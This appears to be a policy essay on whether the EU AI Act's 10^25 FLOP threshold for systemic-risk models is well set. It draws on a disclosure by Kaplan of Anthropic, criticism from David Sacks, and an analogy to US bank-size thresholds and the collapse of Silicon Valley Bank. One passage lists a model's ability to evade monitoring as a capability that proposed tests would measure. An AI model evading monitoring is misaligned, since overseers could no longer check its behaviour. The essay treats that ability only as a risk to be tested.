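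Supporters of 10^26 can reasonably reply that Kaplan wrote "most", and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the LessWrong thread. A company with one model over the line already needs a safety framework and people to run it, so it may treat its smaller models with similar care. On this view, a threshold only has to cover one model from each leading developer. That works for a company with a very large model, but not for one that reaches the frontier entirely through efficiency. Such a company is also more likely to be new and to lack a safety team.

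The figures also come from a single developer with its own position in the debate over regulation, and they don't show how much compute OpenAI or Google used. They don't show that 10^25 is the right threshold either. If many frontier models used "considerably less" than 10^26, some future one may use less than 10^25, and the current threshold would exclude it too.

The United States is having a similar argument. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, criticized a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP for federal safety rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, so the rules would burden smaller developers and help the big laboratories. Kaplan's post appeared four days later. If several frontier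 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, then the cutoff is less than ten times below them, and much of the gap Sacks described is between the largest training runs and the most efficient ones. His point about costs still holds, since a small company with an unremarkable model at 2 × 10^25 would have to comply or argue for an exemption.

Under Recital 111, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute was a fairly strong predictor in 2023, when the best models were also the biggest. It still separates models that cost a few thousand euros from those that cost many millions. Among expensive models, it is now a poor predictor, and raising or lowering the threshold tenfold doesn't improve it.

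Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on a different proxy, pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so an efficient model couldn't avoid a loss limit as it can a compute limit. But pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Radar Digital reports Kaplan's worry that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers to do more of that. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and AI's role in developing new systems, with outside evaluators checking. That looks like a better description of the risk but a worse trigger, because nobody could calculate it before training or apply it without a long argument.

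### The American line for large banks

The United States has raised a numerical threshold for systemic risk before. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Size was a proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do, and a bank with $60 billion in plain loans couldn't avoid those standards by showing that it was harmless.

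Regional banks spent years arguing that the threshold for stricter standards was too low. In 2015 the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank told the Senate that banks like his didn't pose systemic risks and asked for a higher threshold. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets if it saw a reason to, and in 2019 it chose lighter requirements for most of them.

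SVB had about $210 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. The government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all of SVB's depositors, even above the usual insurance limit. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the changes since 2018 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that SVB would have fallen short of the older rules' liquidity requirement. Supervisors had also noticed problems and acted too slowly, so the old line might not have saved the bank. The case does show that a bank in good standing can become a systemic problem within a few years, and that the proxy had correctly indicated the risk all along.

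Raising the AI Act's compute line to 10^26 would create a middle zone much like the one for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, where extra duties apply only if the regulator decides that they should. The Federal Reserve had that power over SVB, and far more staff and data than the AI Office has, but it didn't use the power in time.

An exit might not have kept the bank line at $50 billion. In theory, harmless banks could have left one by one and had less reason to attack the number. But the same 2010 law also let a council of regulators designate individual financial companies that weren't banks, and it designated four: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. By October 2018 none was still designated. MetLife won in court, and the council released the others, in GE Capital's case after the company had shrunk drastically. Neither the plain threshold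 nor the individual designations gave much protection as memory of the crisis faded and a more sympathetic government took office, and both gave way within a decade.

A developer can go from a minor model to a frontier one in a single training run, whereas banks usually grew slowly enough for supervisors to notice before they became large. Even Silicon Valley Bank, which grew exceptionally fast for a bank, took about two years to roughly triple in size.

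### A rebuttal standard still untested

The Commission has not published a decision on a rebuttal, so nobody outside it knows how strong the evidence must be. The EU's highest court has yet to rule on what "manifestly" means even in the Digital Markets Act. The Commission also hasn't shown how far behind the most advanced models a model must be to rebut the presumption, or whether one outstanding capability is enough to keep it in the systemic-risk class.

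Kaplan's disclosure weakens one argument that providers are likely to make. A provider at 3 × 10^25 FLOP could once have pointed to training runs 30 times as large and suggested that its own model must be far behind. Some frontier models have now been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so modest compute is weaker evidence of modest ability. The provider will have to rely more on test results, which take longer to check and are easier to manipulate.

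Those results will often be forecasts, which reinforcement learning makes less reliable. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training than o3, one of the company's reasoning models, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149. The companies measure pre-training differently and the test conditions varied, so the gap is only a rough guide. But a regulator judging the two models by their pre-training would have ranked them in the wrong order. A cautious official could accept a forecast only if the provider also set a limit on later reinforcement learning, and reopen the decision if the provider exceeded it.

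The AI Office has some help checking what providers tell it. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to support model testing. The European Commission has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations. An engineer who knows that a model far outperformed its forecast may be the only person able to reveal that a rebuttal should have failed.
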